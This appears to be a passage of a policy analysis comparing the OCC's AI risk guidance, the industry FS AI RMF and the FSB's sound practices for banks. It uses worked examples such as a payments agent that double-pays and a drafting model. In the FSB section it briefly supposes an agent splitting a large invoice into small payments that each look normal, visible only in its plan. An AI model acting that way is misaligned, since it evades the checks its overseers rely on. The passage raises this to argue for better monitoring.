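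The OCC also described what it calls an illustrative method for ranking uses of AI by risk. The ranking depends less on technical sophistication than on the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also look at whether it can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are, how wide the system's permissions are, and which other systems depend on it. A bank would reconsider the ranking after a material change, such as giving the system the power to approve refunds.

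The OCC's executive summary ties the document to the April guidance on models and to banks' existing risk management. Neither that summary nor Morrison Foerster's mentions the FS AI RMF. The OCC's omission is a little surprising, since the OCC is part of Treasury and belongs to the committee of regulators that helped produce the FS AI RMF. It may have wanted to avoid appearing to endorse an industry-written list. An examiner who follows the OCC's summary has no instruction to ask for a bank's adoption stage or its completed matrix.

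A separate rule limits what an examiner can do with either framework. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) explains that the OCC and FDIC have ended supervisory recommendations, which let examiners suggest improvements that no law required. They now have to issue a matter requiring attention (a formal finding that the bank must correct), take enforcement action or cite a violation of law instead. The agencies also committed to basing their more serious findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

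Suppose an OCC examiner notices that a bank has no list of its AI tools. Before the rule, she could have recommended that it make one, perhaps using the FS AI RMF as a model. Now she would have to show that the missing list contributed to a breach of law or to a problem serious enough for a formal finding. She can still ask about the list, and many banks would make one in response. But the rule makes it harder for a voluntary framework to become a requirement through small suggestions, as some lawyers expected the FS AI RMF to. The rule doesn't bind state supervisors or the Federal Reserve.

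### A payments agent and a drafting model

The OCC considers that a simple rules-based agent that starts payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model used for drafting. A numerical example shows where this approach differs from the FS AI RMF's.

Suppose the agent pays any invoice under $10,000 that matches a purchase order. It handles 50 invoices an hour, averaging $2,500 each. If a software error makes it pay each invoice twice, the bank overpays by $125,000 an hour until someone stops the agent, and may have trouble recovering the money. The drafting model is a state-of-the-art language model that writes memos about branch repairs. If it invents a price for a new roof, the error has no effect until a manager reads the memo and acts on it.

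| | Payments agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | Money leaves the bank | A memo contains an error |
| Agency transferred | It sends payments without approval | It takes no action |
| Human oversight | An employee checks the daily total | A manager reads every draft |
| Sensible controls under the OCC's approach | Spending limits, frequent tests and a quick way to stop it | Basic rules for staff and occasional checks |
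| FS AI RMF stage if it is the firm's only AI | Embedded, 230 objectives | Minimal, 126 objectives |

If the two tools belong to different banks, the two frameworks roughly agree. The bank with the agent uses AI autonomously in a critical function, so it is probably at the Embedded stage. The bank with the drafting model uses AI only for a non-critical task.

The framework and the OCC's approach lead to different results when one bank has both tools. Suppose the bank with the drafting model buys the payments agent. Its adoption stage rises from Minimal to Embedded because the stage depends on the firm's most demanding use of AI, and 104 more objectives apply to the firm. The drafting model hasn't changed, and a mistake in a memo does no more harm than before. Under the OCC's approach, the drafting model would still need only light controls, and the bank would focus the new work on the agent.

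A bank using the FS AI RMF can also underestimate the agent. A manager might think of the agent as ordinary accounting software because it follows fixed rules and learns nothing. If the manager leaves it out of the questionnaire for that reason, the bank stays at Minimal and skips 104 objectives, including some that might have caught the double payments. The OCC's example makes this mistake less likely because it explicitly describes a rules-based agent.

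But the OCC's approach depends on a correct description of what each tool does, and a tool's use can change even if its software doesn't. If staff begin to use the drafting model to summarise loan applications for the credit committee, an invented revenue figure could lead to a bad loan. The tool would still only draft internal text, but its errors would now affect lending, and a bank that had ranked it only once would miss the change. Banks therefore have good reason to write down what a tool is not for, as well as what it is for, and to ask staff from time to time how they use it.

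Human oversight can also lower the agent's risk. If an employee had to release each payment, a double payment would go through only if she missed it. The OCC's method would directly reflect this lower risk. The bank's FS AI RMF stage might also fall, perhaps to Evolving, but only if no other answer kept the bank at Embedded.

### Following both frameworks

A bank can follow both the FS AI RMF and the supervisors' guidance, because neither forbids anything the other recommends. It could use the framework to decide which subjects to cover and the OCC's factors to decide how much work each tool needs.

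Under MS-2.4.1, the objective on monitoring AI in use, the bank with both tools could check the agent for duplicate payments every five minutes and send an alert after the second one. For the drafting model, it could ask ten employees twice a year whether they had found serious errors. Both count as monitoring, and the bank could explain the difference to an auditor in a short note on the consequences of failure. Monitoring the drafting model as closely as the agent would not break any rule, but it would waste money.

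The documents differ on where AI risk belongs in a bank's records. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Because the FS AI RMF treats AI as an enterprise-wide risk, some banks may create a new register for it. That is allowed, but the same problem could then be recorded in two places, possibly with different owners. For example, a double payment would appear in the AI register as a system failure and in the operational risk register as a loss.

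The bank could instead keep its existing register and add a label to every risk that involves AI. The double payment would remain an operational risk, and a discriminatory loan model would remain a compliance risk. A manager could filter by the label to see all the AI risks together. This would satisfy the OCC's preference and still give the bank what it needs for the FS AI RMF.

The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by its framework, but lawyers already advise banks to prepare with it. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli suggests that banks begin by documenting what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach, and who can shut them down. He also recommends reviewing vendor contracts and incident plans, particularly for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

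This is sensible even if no examiner ever asks, and a community bank could do it in a few days. It is also a good place to start with the FS AI RMF, because the answers would give the bank most of its inventory and much of what it needs for the questionnaire, and would show which tools deserve attention before it turns to the rest of the objectives.

The OCC plans to update its framework regularly in response to feedback. In its feedback, CRI could propose a table matching the OCC framework's sixteen components to CRI's 230 objectives. CRI has already made a similar table for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Banks supervised by the OCC could then use one set of records for both frameworks, and the OCC wouldn't have to endorse CRI's objectives.

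### Bowman's case for a lighter touch

In July 2026, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Her position is close to the OCC's and fits the April guidance, under which a bank has to do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model.

It fits less well with the FS AI RMF's Minimal stage. If Bowman is right that low-risk uses deserve little supervision, the stage's 126 objectives look excessive for a bank whose staff use AI only to summarise emails. CRI could fairly reply that such a bank can address many of them in a sentence each, because the tool does so little.

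It is difficult to decide in advance which uses are low-risk enough for a lighter touch. The drafting model in the example was harmless until staff used it on loan applications. A supervisor who stopped asking about such tools altogether might not learn of the change until the bank had made bad loans. Under a reasonable version of Bowman's approach, supervisors would require little for a low-risk tool but still expect the bank to notice when its use changes. Her later call for boards to be active in preventing cyber incidents suggests that she didn't mean the lighter touch to apply to security.

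### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published twelve draft sound practices for financial firms' use of AI in June 2026 and a final version in October. The FSB cannot impose rules on banks, but its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, and these members often draw on its work when they write national rules.

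The draft shared the OCC's concern with agents. According to Shankar, who replied to the consultation as an individual, it suggested that firms set boundaries on what an agent may do, give each agent its own identifier, test it with simulated attacks, control how it carries out transactions, and monitor its intermediate steps as well as its results. Monitoring intermediate steps could help with an agent that splits a large invoice into small payments, because each payment looks normal and the problem is visible only in the agent's plan.

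Shankar considers these suggestions sound but criticises the tenth practice, on human oversight. In one of the draft's examples, a person intervenes when an AI system reports low confidence in its output. In another, a customer service employee steps in only when software detects that the customer is frustrated. In both cases, an automated system triggers the human review, so if that system fails, oversight can fail too.

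Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, 100 of them wrong, and reports low confidence in only 20 of those 100. An employee who reviews only the low-confidence answers would miss the other 80 errors. Those are probably more dangerous, since a customer is likely to believe a confident answer and has no reason to become frustrated. If she also read a random 5% of all the answers, she would see about four of the 80 each month, which might be enough to reveal a pattern.

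Shankar's criticism applies equally to the American documents. A human on the loop, in the OCC's sense, may be able to intervene but never learn that something is wrong. A bank working on GV-3.2.1, the FS AI RMF's human oversight objective, could improve its evidence by recording who or what decides which cases a reviewer sees.

The twelve practices and the 230 objectives differ in their level of detail, so a multinational bank could use the objectives to carry out the practices. It is unclear whether the FSB's final report cites the FS AI RMF, as CRI had requested.

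A citation could have helped a bank with branches in London and Singapore persuade supervisors there to accept records it had already prepared in New York, though it would not have made the framework binding in any country. Without a citation, the bank can still offer those records, but it may have to explain what the framework is and why an American industry group wrote it.
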